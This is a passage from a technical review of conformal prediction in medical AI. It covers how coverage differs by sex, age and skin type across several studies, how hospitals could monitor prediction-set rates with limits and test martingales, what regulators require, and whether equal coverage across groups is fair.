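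The excess comes mainly from people who did not develop dementia. Their coverage was 98.8%, compared with 91.8% for those who did. Half of the participants in the first phase of ADNI developed dementia, but only 17.8% did in the later phases. The people who stayed free of dementia were apparently easier to recognise in the later phases, so thresholds from the first phase were higher than necessary. Bondade acknowledges that the guarantee does not cover such a change in population and that the 96.9% is only an observation.

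Even with coverage at exactly 90%, this study would have been an unlikely place to find a gap between women and men:

- Over the whole study, 31% of women and 33% of men developed dementia, so prevalence was almost the same.
- Bondade set a separate threshold for each outcome, which prevents the rarer outcome from losing coverage.
- Sex is not among the listed inputs of the model.

The result is reassuring about this model, but it does not test pooled calibration or settle whether coverage varies with age. People who developed dementia were about two years older on average, and Bondade does not report coverage by age. The 91.8% coverage for people who developed dementia matches 67 of 73, which gives a confidence interval from 83% to 96%. Splitting these 73 people by sex or age would leave groups too small to measure coverage precisely.

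### How many patients a test needs

If true coverage in a group is 86% instead of 90%, as it was for men in the heart attack study, a study needs about 480 test patients from that group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The heart attack study tested about 41,000 men. If true coverage is 82%, as it was for people over 60 in the fatty liver study, about 130 patients are enough. The fatty liver study had enough older people to detect a shortfall of that size, but not one as small as the shortfall for men in the heart attack study.

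These numbers treat the threshold as fixed. With pooled calibration, all groups share one threshold, so an unlucky calibration set of the kind Kladny and colleagues warn about affects them all. With a few hundred calibration patients, coverage can easily be 2 percentage points too low in every group, or 2 points too high. Comparing groups with each other is then more informative than comparing each group with 90%. In the fatty liver study, for example, coverage for women was 90.6%, which could be above 90% partly because of a lucky calibration set.

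Coverage in very small groups can look alarmingly low by chance. Bondade also measured coverage at the ten largest test sites and found 77% at one site and at least 92% at the others. The site with 77% coverage had only 13 patients, 10 of whom were covered, and its confidence interval ran from 50% to 92%.

### Skin images and the size of prediction sets

Two studies of skin images are often relevant to discussions of fairness, but they measured group differences in other ways. In the earlier study, *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) classified 16,577 photographs into 114 skin conditions and grouped them by the six Fitzpatrick skin types, from lightest to darkest. The photographs had no information on sex or age. They measured unfairness as the average difference in coverage between two skin types.

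| Target | Difference in coverage, pooled → separate | Difference in number of labels, pooled → separate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 → 2.5 points | 3.7 → 10.0 |
| 80% | 3.1 → 2.8 points | 3.1 → 7.4 |
| 70% | 4.8 → 3.1 points | 8.2 → 43.8 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that separate calibration reduces differences in coverage over a wide range of targets. But at 90%, the target most medical studies use, the coverage difference was already small enough to be mostly noise and did not shrink, and separate calibration nearly tripled the difference in the number of labels per set. The lightest and darkest skin types got the largest sets. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because the lightest type had more malignant conditions and the darkest made up only about 4% of the photographs. They consider larger sets for such groups useful because they show clinicians where the classifier is less certain.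 But a set with dozens of the 114 possible conditions gives little guidance.

In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) compared prediction set sizes by sex and age but did not report coverage for either sex or any age group. They classified images from the ISIC 2019 collection into eight skin conditions with a coverage target of 80%, using 1,488 images for calibration and 4,654 for testing. To counter the imbalance between conditions, they trained more often on those that were harder to classify. Most prediction sets had one or two labels.

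Instead, they report what they call A2 accuracy, the share of images of a condition for which the true diagnosis is one of the two most probable labels in the set. They put it between 80% and 100% in both sexes and all three age bands. A label has to be in the set to count, so coverage is at least as high as A2 accuracy and would be at least 80% for every condition in every group. But they also report that overall coverage matched the target almost exactly. Both can be true only if coverage was close to 80% for almost every combination of condition and group, which does not fit a range that extends to 100%.

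Some of these combinations also contain very few images. The rarest condition, a harmless growth called dermatofibroma, had 239 images, so a fifth of them would be about 48 test images. Divided among two sexes and three age bands, that would average about eight images per group. Small prediction sets in every group would not establish fairness, since a classifier can give one group small sets that often omit the correct diagnosis.

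### Lowest and highest coverage by study

The studies examined different numbers of groups, which affects the gap between their highest and lowest coverage. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of hospital records with missing measurements, warns that picking the worst of many overlapping groups inflates the apparent gap. Where a study reports groups defined by sex and age, the table therefore uses only those. Coverage is under pooled calibration unless noted otherwise.

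| Study | Groups | Target | Lowest | Highest | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues, past heart attack | sex, three age bands | 90% | 82% (60 and over) | 99% (18–39) | separate calibration by sex and age, or the hybrid |
| Zhong and colleagues, Alzheimer's biomarkers (ranges) | men, 80 and over | 90% | 85% (80 and over) | 91% (men, ADNI) | separate thresholds, larger calibration sets, pooled minimum |
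| Tassopoulou and colleagues, brain volumes (ranges) | sex and four other attributes | 90% | below 90% in most groups | no exact figures | separate calibration |
| Zhang, fatty liver disease | sex, three age bands | 90% | 90% (60 and over) | 92% (under 40) | none |
| Bondade, conversion to dementia | sex | 90% | 96.5% (men) | 96.8% (women) | calibrated by outcome from the start |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues, skin conditions | sex, three age bands | 80% | not reported | not reported | more training on difficult conditions |
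| Lu and colleagues, skin conditions | six skin types | 90% | average difference of 2.2 points | | separate calibration, with no improvement at 90% |

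## Monitoring the rates of each group in use

The studies above measured coverage on patients whose diagnoses the researchers already knew. A hospital that uses a conformal predictor sees each prediction set immediately, but may wait weeks or years for the diagnosis that shows whether the set was right. In the study of mild memory problems, the outcome took up to four years. Bellotti and Zhao point out that developers can compare the size of prediction sets between groups without knowing outcomes, which matters most when outcomes come late, as with patient survival. A hospital can also track the shares of empty, single-label and two-label sets without knowing outcomes. A shift in these shares among women over 60 can be an early sign that something has changed for that group, but the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses to tell whether coverage has fallen.

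### A procedure for each cell of sex and age

A hospital could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the cells in advance, for example two sexes by four age bands. For each cell, record the share of patients who get an empty set, only "healthy", only "disease", or both labels. These baseline patients should have played no part in training or calibration.
2. Set an upper and a lower limit for each rate, based on how many patients the cell receives and how many false alarms staff can tolerate.
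3. At the end of each period, compare each cell's counts with its own limits.
4. If a count crosses a limit, look for a cause, such as a new scanner, a test that doctors have stopped ordering or a software update.
5. Whether or not there is an alarm, confirm the diagnoses of some patients in every cell and estimate coverage.
6. If coverage has fallen, recalibrate the cell on recent patients with confirmed diagnoses. Then record a new baseline, because new thresholds produce new rates.

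The lower limits matter because a classifier can defer few patients and still be badly wrong, as two of the chronic kidney disease models were.

When the scores for the two labels add up to one, a cell's thresholds can produce empty sets or two-label sets, but not both, so one of these rates stays at zero until the next recalibration. If an empty set appears in a cell whose thresholds rule them out, someone has changed the software or a threshold.

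The baseline rate is uncertain. If 6 of 300 women in a cell had an empty set, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. With 60 empty sets among 3,000 women, the interval would be about 1.5% to 2.6%.

### How many patients an alarm needs

Suppose a cell receives 60 patients a month and its true baseline rate of empty sets is 2%, or 1.2 patients a month on average. If the hospital raises an alarm at four or more, the chance of an alarm at a rate $p$ is

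$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{60}{k} p^k (1-p)^{60-k} .$$

At $p = 2\%$, this gives a false alarm in 3.2% of months. If the rate doubles to 4%, the hospital detects the increase in only 22% of months. The table compares this limit with a stricter one and with the results for a cell of 600 patients.

| Patients per period | Alarm at | False alarms in one cell | False alarm in at least one of eight cells | Chance of catching a doubling |
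|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 3.2% | 23% | 22% |
| 60 | 5 | 0.7% | 5.5% | 9% |
| 600 | 19 | 3.6% | 25% | 88% |
| 600 | 22 | 0.6% | 4.4% | 69% |

With eight cells of 60 patients and an alarm limit of four, a false alarm occurs in one of the cells about every four months. If the rate in one cell really doubles, its alarm takes about four and a half months to go off. Staff would probably learn to ignore such a system. The stricter limit solves that problem but hardly ever detects a doubling. The baseline is also uncertain. If a cell's true rate was 4% all along, it would give an alarm in 22% of months even though nothing had changed.

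Common set types are easier to monitor. Suppose 20% of a cell's patients normally get both labels, and an alarm is raised when at least 19 of the 60 patients seen in a month do. This would give a false alarm in 2.2% of months and detect a doubling of that rate 93% of the time. A monthly check is therefore worthwhile in cells where two-label sets are common, but monitoring rare empty sets requires many more patients.

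### Adding up evidence over months

A cell with 60 patients a month takes ten months to reach 600. Waiting for all 600 delays the detection of a change in the first month, and a change in the ninth month would hardly affect the total. Checking the running total every week doesn't help, because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

Betting gives a way to look after every patient. Start with a capital of 1. Multiply it by $0.04/0.02 = 2$ when a patient gets an empty set and by $0.96/0.98 \approx 0.98$ otherwise. If the rate is still 2%, the average factor is $0.02 \times 2 + 0.98 \times 0.96/0.98 = 1$, so nobody can expect to profit. A process with this property is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital $S_n$ ever reaches a level $c$ is limited:

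$$P(\text{there is an } n \text{ with } S_n \ge c) \le 1/c .$$

If the alarm is set at 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however often staff look. If the rate has doubled to 4%, 24 empty sets among 600 patients bring the capital to about 117. The bet therefore also takes roughly 600 patients, but it doesn't require a fixed period. The 1% limit assumes that the baseline rate is 2% or less.

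The same bet can test coverage once diagnoses arrive. The capital doubles when the set misses the true diagnosis and shrinks to 8/9 of its value when the set contains it. As long as coverage is at least 90%, the capital cannot grow on average. If coverage has fallen to 80%, the capital reaches 100 after roughly 100 confirmed diagnoses. If coverage has fallen to 85%, this takes about 380 diagnoses with suitably smaller stakes. An alarm can come from a change since the first day or from an unlucky calibration that left a small group with 85% coverage from the start. The hospital should recalibrate in either case.

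Conformal test martingales use more of the information in each diagnosis. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) compute a p-value for each new case's true label by ranking its score among all the cases so far, breaking ties at random. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The martingale bets against this by multiplying its capital after each case by $1 + \varepsilon(p - 0.5)$, where $\varepsilon$ is −1, 0 or 1. A bet on small p-values ($\varepsilon = -1$) turns 1 into 1.45 when $p$ is 0.05 and into 0.55 when $p$ is 0.95. The method spreads its capital over the three bets and slowly shifts it between them. To monitor women, a hospital would rank each woman's score only among women's scores.

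Vovk and his co-authors trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red ones. With the alarm threshold set at 100, the median delay before an alarm was 55 wines for a neural network and 70 for a random forest. The random forest's delay was 222 wines when the score ignored whether a prediction was too high or too low. A version that used only the distance from each wine's features to the nearest training example needed no labels and had a median delay of 29 wines.

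When nothing changes, the capital shrinks, which makes a later change harder to detect. In the bet on empty sets, 600 patients at the baseline rate reduce the capital from 1 to about 0.02. If the rate then doubled, it would take about another 1,000 patients to trigger an alarm. Vovk and colleagues therefore also use the CUSUM procedure, which compares the capital with its lowest earlier value, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the growth since every earlier case. Both will eventually give false alarms. With a threshold of $c$, the average wait for a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least $c$ cases, so a threshold of 100 is far too low for a clinic. Vovk and colleagues used thresholds of 10,000 for CUSUM and a million for Shiryaev–Roberts in their comparison.

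### When the mix of patients changes

Suppose 4% of younger patients and 60% of older patients get both labels. If older patients make up 30% of the total, the overall rate is $0.7 \times 4\% + 0.3 \times 60\% = 20.8\%$. If their share rises to 50%, perhaps because a geriatric ward has opened, the overall rate becomes 32%. A monitor that tracks only the overall rate would raise an alarm, although the rate within each group has not changed.

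A change in the mix of patients can alter overall coverage, depending on how the thresholds were calibrated. If younger and older patients have separate thresholds, each with 90% coverage, overall coverage stays at 90%. If a pooled threshold covers 94% of younger patients and 81% of older ones, overall coverage falls from 90% to 87.5% when the share of older patients rises from about 30% to 50%.

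A change in the patient mix can also hide a problem. If the share of older patients falls from 30% to 25% while their two-label rate rises from 60% to 70%, the overall rate only falls from 20.8% to 20.5%. Monitoring each cell separately avoids both errors as long as the mix within each cell stays the same. That mix can change too, for example if the proportion of women over 90 grows in a cell for women over 70.

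Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try to separate harmless changes from harmful ones. They illustrate the problem with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from age:

- More young adults arrive. The model knows this group well and their risk is easy to predict, so no alarm is needed.
- The patients are much older than any in the training data, so the predictions become unreliable.
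- A new microbe causes severe illness in children. The ages stay the same, but their relation to sepsis changes.

Their method runs two martingales, one using only the features and the other using the outcomes as well. When the features change, the second martingale gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new patients. If this restores evenly spread p-values, the change was harmless and there is no alarm. If the reweighting fails, both martingales grow. If only the martingale with outcomes grows, the relation between features and outcome has probably changed.

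On a survey of American medical spending, an ordinary martingale gave an alarm after a shift that had increased coverage, while the reweighted one did not. For harmful shifts in the same data, the reweighted martingale took an average of 116 cases to give an alarm, compared with 537 for a method that tracks coverage errors directly. At that average, a cell with 60 patients a month would need about two months of confirmed diagnoses, plus the time it takes to confirm them.

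In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) object that conformal monitoring gives an alarm only after prediction sets have grown, cannot tell a change in the patients from a change in the disease, and does not identify the affected subgroup. WATCH at least partly addresses the second objection, and monitoring each cell separately addresses the third for groups that the hospital has listed. The first is harder to address. Dolin and colleagues prefer statistical tests that compare patients before and after deployment. Tests that use only the features can react sooner, but they have the blind spot described next.

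### Changes that set types cannot show

Once the thresholds are fixed, a patient's prediction set depends only on their features. If the patients' features stay the same, so do the rates of all the set types, even if the relationship between features and disease changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes the general argument that no statistic calculated from features alone can detect a change in how features relate to outcomes.

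Suppose a cell of 1,000 patients has 90% coverage, and the odds of disease later double for every patient while the recorded features stay the same. A new strain could cause this, or doctors could adopt a wider definition of the disease.

| | Only "healthy" | Only "disease" | Both labels | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, before and after | 800 | 100 | 100 | |
| Wrong sets before | 60 | 40 | 0 | 90.0% |
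| Wrong sets after | 112 | 25 | 0 | 86.3% |

The set types are identical in both periods, but almost twice as many sick patients get a set that contains only "healthy".

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models pretrained to make predictions from tables, produced such changes artificially in ten datasets. In nine of them, a monitor without labels flagged a change no more often than when there was none, although accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. The 98-point fall is an extreme case, because it means that almost every label had changed.

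When a disease becomes more common, the change is usually easier to see, because the additional sick patients bring their symptoms with them. The same study found that monitors detected changes in label frequency whenever these shifted the features enough. But the rate of each set type may change very little. If 10% of healthy patients and 30% of sick patients get both labels, doubling the prevalence from 5% to 10% raises the two-label rate only from 11% to 12%. With calibration by label, such a change would not harm coverage for either sick or healthy patients, provided sick patients look the same as before.

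Some researchers test whether a model's error has risen, instead of whether the data have changed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes alarms that go off when a model's running error rises too far, with a limit on false alarms. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to do this without any diagnoses from the patients the model is used on, so it cannot detect a harmful shift that leaves the features unchanged.

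Martingales that use the true diagnoses can miss a different kind of change, one that leaves the p-values evenly spread. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs an example in which a feature and an outcome both start with an average of 0 and then move to averages of 20 and 10. The old and new data do not overlap, but the relation between feature and outcome stays the same, and the martingale does not detect the change. A much smaller shift that altered this relation raised the martingale's value above $10^{255}$. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) also constructs a change that the martingale misses, by replacing images of digits with carefully selected images of letters.

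This limitation does not matter for overall coverage, which holds whenever the p-values remain evenly spread, but it can hide changes in coverage within groups. If coverage falls from 90% to 80% among women and rises to 100% among equally many men, overall coverage is unchanged, and a martingale for all patients together may barely grow. A separate martingale for each sex would detect the problem.

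### Which diagnoses to confirm

Patients with "disease" in their set get further tests, while many of those with only "healthy" go home without a confirmed diagnosis. Suppose the hospital in the table confirms the diagnosis of all 200 patients with "disease" in their set and nobody else's. Measured coverage then rises from 80% before the change to 87.5% after it, while true coverage falls by almost 4 points.

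The hospital can correct this by also confirming the diagnoses of a random sample of patients whose set contains only "healthy", then weighting each kind of set by its share of the cell. This can take few diagnoses, because the hospital can score two-label and empty sets without them and needs to confirm diagnoses only for patients with a single label.

In the heart attack study, separate calibration gave both labels to 71% of people aged 60 and over, and 34% of the single labels given to the others were wrong. Confirming the diagnoses of 100 people with a single label would give an estimate of the group's coverage with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A random sample of the whole group would need about 480 diagnoses for the same precision. To measure coverage among sick patients, however, a hospital must also find out how many patients with two-label or empty sets are sick.

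### An early demonstration on prostate biopsies

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) showed that conformal prediction can detect when a classifier is given unfamiliar data. The researchers trained a system to detect cancer in images of 6,951 biopsies from a Stockholm screening trial of men aged 50 to 69. They used another 837 biopsies for calibration, with separate thresholds for cancer and benign tissue and a confidence level of 99.9%. On 794 further biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, one prediction set omitted the true diagnosis, while the classifier alone made 14 errors. Both labels appeared in 22% of the sets, and no set was empty.

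The stated 99.9% is higher than the coverage the method guarantees. The standard formula can rule out a label at that level only if the label has at least 999 calibration cases, and there were only 366 cancers and 471 benign biopsies. Olsson and colleagues describe a p-value that does not count the new case. With so few calibration cases, this makes the highest calibration score the threshold, so average coverage for cancer is 366/367, or 99.7%. The one missed cancer among 354 is consistent with that figure.

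They looked for differences between sites by comparing the distribution of predictions in the calibration set with the distribution in each external set. The comparison used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They repeatedly drew samples of increasing size to estimate how many biopsies the test needed to detect a difference at the 5% level.

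| What differed from the training data | Biopsies available | Biopsies needed | Share that were benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 449 | 49 | 20% |
| Laboratory and scanner | 330 | 10 | 33% |
| Laboratory, scanner and pathologist | 1,220 | 12 | 71% |

The scanner result is the most convincing because the researchers scanned the same 449 slides on both machines, and the test showed no difference when they trained and tested on the same machine. The other two comparisons had no such control. Benign biopsies made up 56% of the calibration set, so part of those differences could come from the mix of cases.

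Samples of 10 or 12 were enough because the differences were large. These results do not suggest that a hospital could detect a drop in coverage from 90% to 86% with so few patients. The sample sizes also apply to a single test. Repeating a test at the 5% significance level every month would give at least one false alarm in 46% of years. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the method prospectively. All their patients were men, and they did not compare age groups.

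The sixth test set is the best evidence for monitoring set types. It had 179 biopsies of rare tissue, such as benign growths that resemble cancer. The share of two-label sets rose from 22% to 80%. The conformal predictor made three errors, while the classifier alone made 44. The paper describes empty sets as a typical sign of cases unlike the training data, but again no set was empty, so monitoring only empty sets would have missed the change. An alarm that goes off when at least six of ten biopsies get two-label sets would go off 97% of the time for biopsies of this kind and 1% of the time for ordinary ones.

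### Hospitals, missing tests and new models

A hospital can also group patients by which tests they have had, which it knows immediately. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* examines these groups with models that predict death in hospital from data collected on the first day in intensive care. The larger of its two datasets has 106,488 patients from 82 American hospitals. The researchers used separate data to pick a measurement that some hospitals recorded far more often than others, usually urine output or blood bicarbonate. They set one threshold for patients with the measurement and another for those without it.

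With patients from all test hospitals combined, separate thresholds reduced the average coverage gap by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points for each of three models in both datasets. Within individual hospitals, the benefit mostly disappeared. The gap shrank by 0.45 points for one model and 0.04 for another, and grew by 0.23 for the third, although chance could explain that increase.

Coverage errors in different hospitals can cancel out when their data are combined. In an example from the study, coverage at one hospital is 80% for patients without the measurement and 100% for those with it, while a second hospital has the opposite pattern. Each group has 90% coverage overall, but each hospital has a 20-point gap between the groups. A manufacturer that monitors women over 60 across all its customers could overlook the same problem. However, splitting the data further by hospital quickly leaves some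 groups with few or no patients. Across ten divisions of the hospitals, nine combinations of hospital and group had no test patients and another 22 had fewer than 40.

The study also shows why a new model needs a new baseline. The table compares two of its models on the larger dataset, both with pooled calibration at 90%.

| | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Overall coverage | 89.6% | 89.5% |
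| Coverage among patients who died | 88.8% | 15.5% |
| Two-label sets | 22.1% | 0% |
| Empty sets | 0% | 4.8% |

The boosted trees ranked patients by risk slightly better than the logistic regression. A hospital that switched to them would see the same overall coverage and no more two-label sets, but the sets of most patients who died would no longer contain "death". The logistic regression gave extra weight to deaths in training and the trees did not, which probably explains most of the difference. Multiplying the trees' predicted odds by four, which leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, raised coverage among deaths from 16% to 59% with separate thresholds, while overall coverage stayed between 89% and 90%. After any software update, a hospital should therefore check coverage among the sick in each group it monitors, as well as the rates of each set type.

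### What regulators ask for

Few manufacturers seem to plan any monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

The FDA's main text on the subject is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA expects developers in this draft to validate performance across representative populations, address bias early and monitor for drift once a product is on the market. The firm's list of expectations does not include prediction sets. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the guidance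 priorities for fiscal year 2027. The FDA (2026) has also asked for comments on monitoring medical devices that use generative AI.

Recalibration changes a product that the FDA has already reviewed. The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a manufacturer describes changes in advance. Such a plan could specify which alarm leads to recalibration, how many confirmed patients each combination of sex and age needs, and how the manufacturer will test the new thresholds.

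The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Their technical documentation must also give the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant to be used on. The Act does not mention prediction sets or specify alarm limits. Bellotti and Zhao expect conformal prediction to help developers show regulators that their uncertainty estimates are reliable. However, "accuracy" has no obvious meaning for a prediction set that contains both labels. To describe performance in a group, a manufacturer would have to report the coverage, the deferral rate and the share of single-label predictions that are wrong.

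## Whether every group should have the same coverage

A hospital that can measure and adjust coverage group by group still has to decide whether the groups' rates should be equal. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, gave the best-known argument that they should. It has three steps:

1. A stated error rate should mean the same for every group. If a hospital says that its prediction sets are right 90% of the time, this should be true for women and for men.
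2. Developers can make prediction sets that meet this requirement, whatever the classifier and the population.
3. Therefore they should.

The argument covers only what a hospital tells people about uncertainty, not what doctors should do with the prediction. Romano and colleagues limited it this way because fairness rules for decisions conflict with each other and can backfire. Their example is Tay–Sachs disease, which is about 100 times more common in infants of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry than in other infants. A model would probably detect a smaller share of cases in the other infants, and forcing the detection rates to match would make its predictions less accurate.

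### Does an honest error rate have to be equal?

A hospital that uses one threshold for all patients could truthfully report, without misleading anyone, that its prediction sets contain the true label for 94% of women and 86% of men. Honesty therefore requires an accurate figure for each group, but not equal coverage. The case for equal coverage needs a further premise, such as that no group should have a higher error rate than another.

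Even then, the argument supports a minimum coverage for every group better than equal coverage. Women with 94% coverage already have the 90% they were promised. Lowering their coverage to 90% would not help men, and it can reduce coverage for sick women, as calibrating each sex separately did in the earlier example.

The second step works well when groups are large and hospitals record them, because hospitals can then calibrate each group separately. Romano and colleagues tested this on a survey of 15,656 Americans, predicting how much medical care each person used, on a logarithmic scale. The simpler of their two methods puts a range around a single prediction. The other, conformalized quantile regression, estimates a low and a high percentile for each person and then adjusts both.

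| Method | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Width of range, non-white | Width of range, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction, pooled | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Single prediction, separate | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| Percentiles, pooled | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| Percentiles, separate | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |

With the percentile method, coverage was almost equal even under pooled calibration, so a better score can achieve much of what separate thresholds do. But whenever coverage was close to equal, white people had wider ranges. Romano and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is itself unfair. They reply that the wider ranges show that the model predicts less well for one group, which equal widths with unequal coverage would hide, and that seeing this may prompt developers to collect more data or measure better features.

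Equal overall coverage can also hide differences between women and men who share the same label. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calibrated women and men separately when predicting people's occupations from short biographies. Coverage still differed between the sexes by 16.1 percentage points in the worst occupation. Because occupation was the label being predicted, this is like comparing sick women with sick men. The paper's method raises the scores of the better-covered sex in an occupation, lowers those of the other sex, and then recalibrates each sex separately. This reduced the worst gap to 9.0 points and barely changed the size of the prediction sets. The method cannot close every gap, because each sex's overall coverage stays fixed, so a gain in one occupation requires a loss in another.

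### Do equal coverage rates help people equally?

A prediction set is useful only if it helps someone reach a better decision. Separate calibration must add labels to a group's sets to raise coverage where patients are harder to classify, and it removes labels from the sets of easier groups. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested how this affects human accuracy.

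Cresswell and colleagues recruited 600 people online, 200 for each of three tasks. The tasks were to identify a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second (20 possible answers), an occupation from a biography (10 answers), and an emotion from a voice recording (8 answers). Each participant answered 50 questions after 20 practice rounds, which gave 30,000 responses. A randomly assigned quarter of the participants in each task worked without help. The others saw prediction sets from pooled calibration, from separate calibration, or from a method that fixes the average number of labels instead of the coverage. The target coverage was 90% for all the sets.

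For each group of people in the photographs, biographies or recordings, they estimated how much the sets improved the participants' odds of a correct answer. The last column of the table is the largest of these improvements divided by the smallest, so 1 means that every group benefited equally.

| Task and groups | Coverage gap, pooled → separate | Gap in labels per set, pooled → separate | Inequality of benefit, pooled → separate |
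|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 11.4 → 2.6 points | 0.75 → 3.16 | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | 2.7 → 0.0 points | 0.03 → 0.43 | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Recordings, by gender | 3.9 → 0.6 points | 0.07 → 0.71 | 1.01 → 1.28 |

In all three tasks, separate calibration made coverage more equal across groups but made the benefit of the prediction sets less equal. Compared with no help, the odds of a correct answer with separately calibrated sets were 37% higher for photographs of younger people and 9% lower for photographs of older people, though the 9% fall was not statistically significant.

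Cresswell and colleagues propose that developers equalize average set size, or the share of single-label sets, instead of coverage. Set size matters, but the results of their third method show that it cannot fully explain unequal benefit. In the biography task, the method's average set sizes for women and men differed by only 0.01 labels, yet the inequality of benefit was 1.34, as high as with separate calibration. In the photograph task, its set sizes were less equal than under pooled calibration, but the benefit was more equal (1.11).

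Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, extended the comparison to five methods and four tasks by having language models answer in place of people. In all three original tasks, pooled and separate calibration ranked the same with language models as with people, but the size of the effect differed. For the voice recordings, the groups' benefits under separate calibration differed by 79% with a language model and 28% with people. In every task, methods with smaller coverage gaps tended to produce less equal benefits, although each trend is based on only five methods.

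Liu and colleagues advise against calibrating by demographic group and recommend grouping similar labels instead. With only two diagnoses, this means either pooled calibration or a separate threshold for each diagnosis. As in the earlier model, neither protects coverage for sick women if the classifier uses the patient's sex, but calibrating by sex and diagnosis together does.

### What equal set sizes would mean in a clinic

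Participants in these experiments had to pick one answer every time, so extra labels could only make the choice harder. By contrast, a doctor who sees both "disease" and "healthy" in the prediction set can order another test. For a sick patient, the larger set may lead to the correct diagnosis.

When there are two possible diagnoses and no empty sets, groups with the same average set size also have the same deferral rate. In the heart attack survey, pooled calibration gave both labels to 59% of people aged 60 and over and to 3.5% of those under 40. Equalizing these rates would not obviously be fairer, because a clinic would have to defer many young people whose predictions were clear or give single labels to many older people whose predictions were uncertain.

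A comparison of deferral rates can also mislead. Suppose 70% of a clinic's female patients and 30% of its male patients are 60 or over, with these shares getting both labels:

| Patients | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 and over | 40% | 45% |
| All ages | 31% | 24% |

Women have the higher rate overall but the lower rate in both age bands, an example of Simpson's paradox. A clinic that equalized the overall rates would widen the gap within each age band. Gao and colleagues found similar reversals in set size in American census data. In each of five years, they found more than 180 combinations of education level and error level where the sex with larger sets overall had smaller sets within that education level.

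### When all the errors fall on the sick

Coverage counts one error when a sick patient's set leaves out "disease" and one error when a healthy patient's set leaves out "healthy". Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how much this can hide in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*. They tested models that predict whether a lung cancer patient will die within two years on 123 patients from another dataset, 28 of whom died. The system released a patient without review if the set contained only "survives", and otherwise sent the patient to a clinician.

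The death rate was lower in the new dataset, so they corrected the predicted risks. Using 31 patients with known outcomes, they shifted everyone's log-odds of death by the same amount until the average predicted risk matched the observed death rate. They then set a pooled threshold on another 31 patients, tested on the remaining 61, and averaged the results over 200 random splits.

For the model based on clinical data, the correction lowered coverage among the patients who died from 100% to 61%, and the system released the other 39% without review. The share of all patients who needed review fell from 100% to 42.5%, and overall coverage hardly changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%, so a hospital that tracked only these two figures would have seen an improvement. Before the correction, all the errors were among survivors. Afterwards, the deaths that the sets missed came to 8.9% of all patients, which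 is almost the entire 9% error rate.

Using a separate threshold for each outcome reduced the share of patients who died that the model released to 1.7%, but sent 95.6% of all patients to review. The calibration sets contained about seven deaths on average, and a 90% threshold needs at least nine. With 55 calibration patients there were nearly always enough deaths, but 84.5% of patients still went to review, probably because the highest score among about a dozen deaths set the threshold. These results come from one small dataset, and the random splits reuse the same 123 patients. Separate thresholds made almost no difference to a second model based on scans, which released about 41% of the patients who died with or without them.

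Equal group coverage can hide the same imbalance. Suppose 20 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men are sick, and coverage is 90% for both sexes, so each group has 100 errors. The errors could be 10 missed cases and 90 false suspicions among women, and 60 missed cases and 40 false suspicions among men. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false suspicion, the errors do more than three times as much harm to men as to women (640 against 190, counting each false suspicion as 1).

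### Guaranteeing predictive value instead

Li and colleagues use the name "conformal triage" for turning prediction sets into decisions to release, flag or defer. Another method with the same name sorts patients into low-risk, high-risk and uncertain groups without building prediction sets. It guarantees the predictive value of the first two groups, so that, for example, at most 5% of the patients in the low-risk group are sick.

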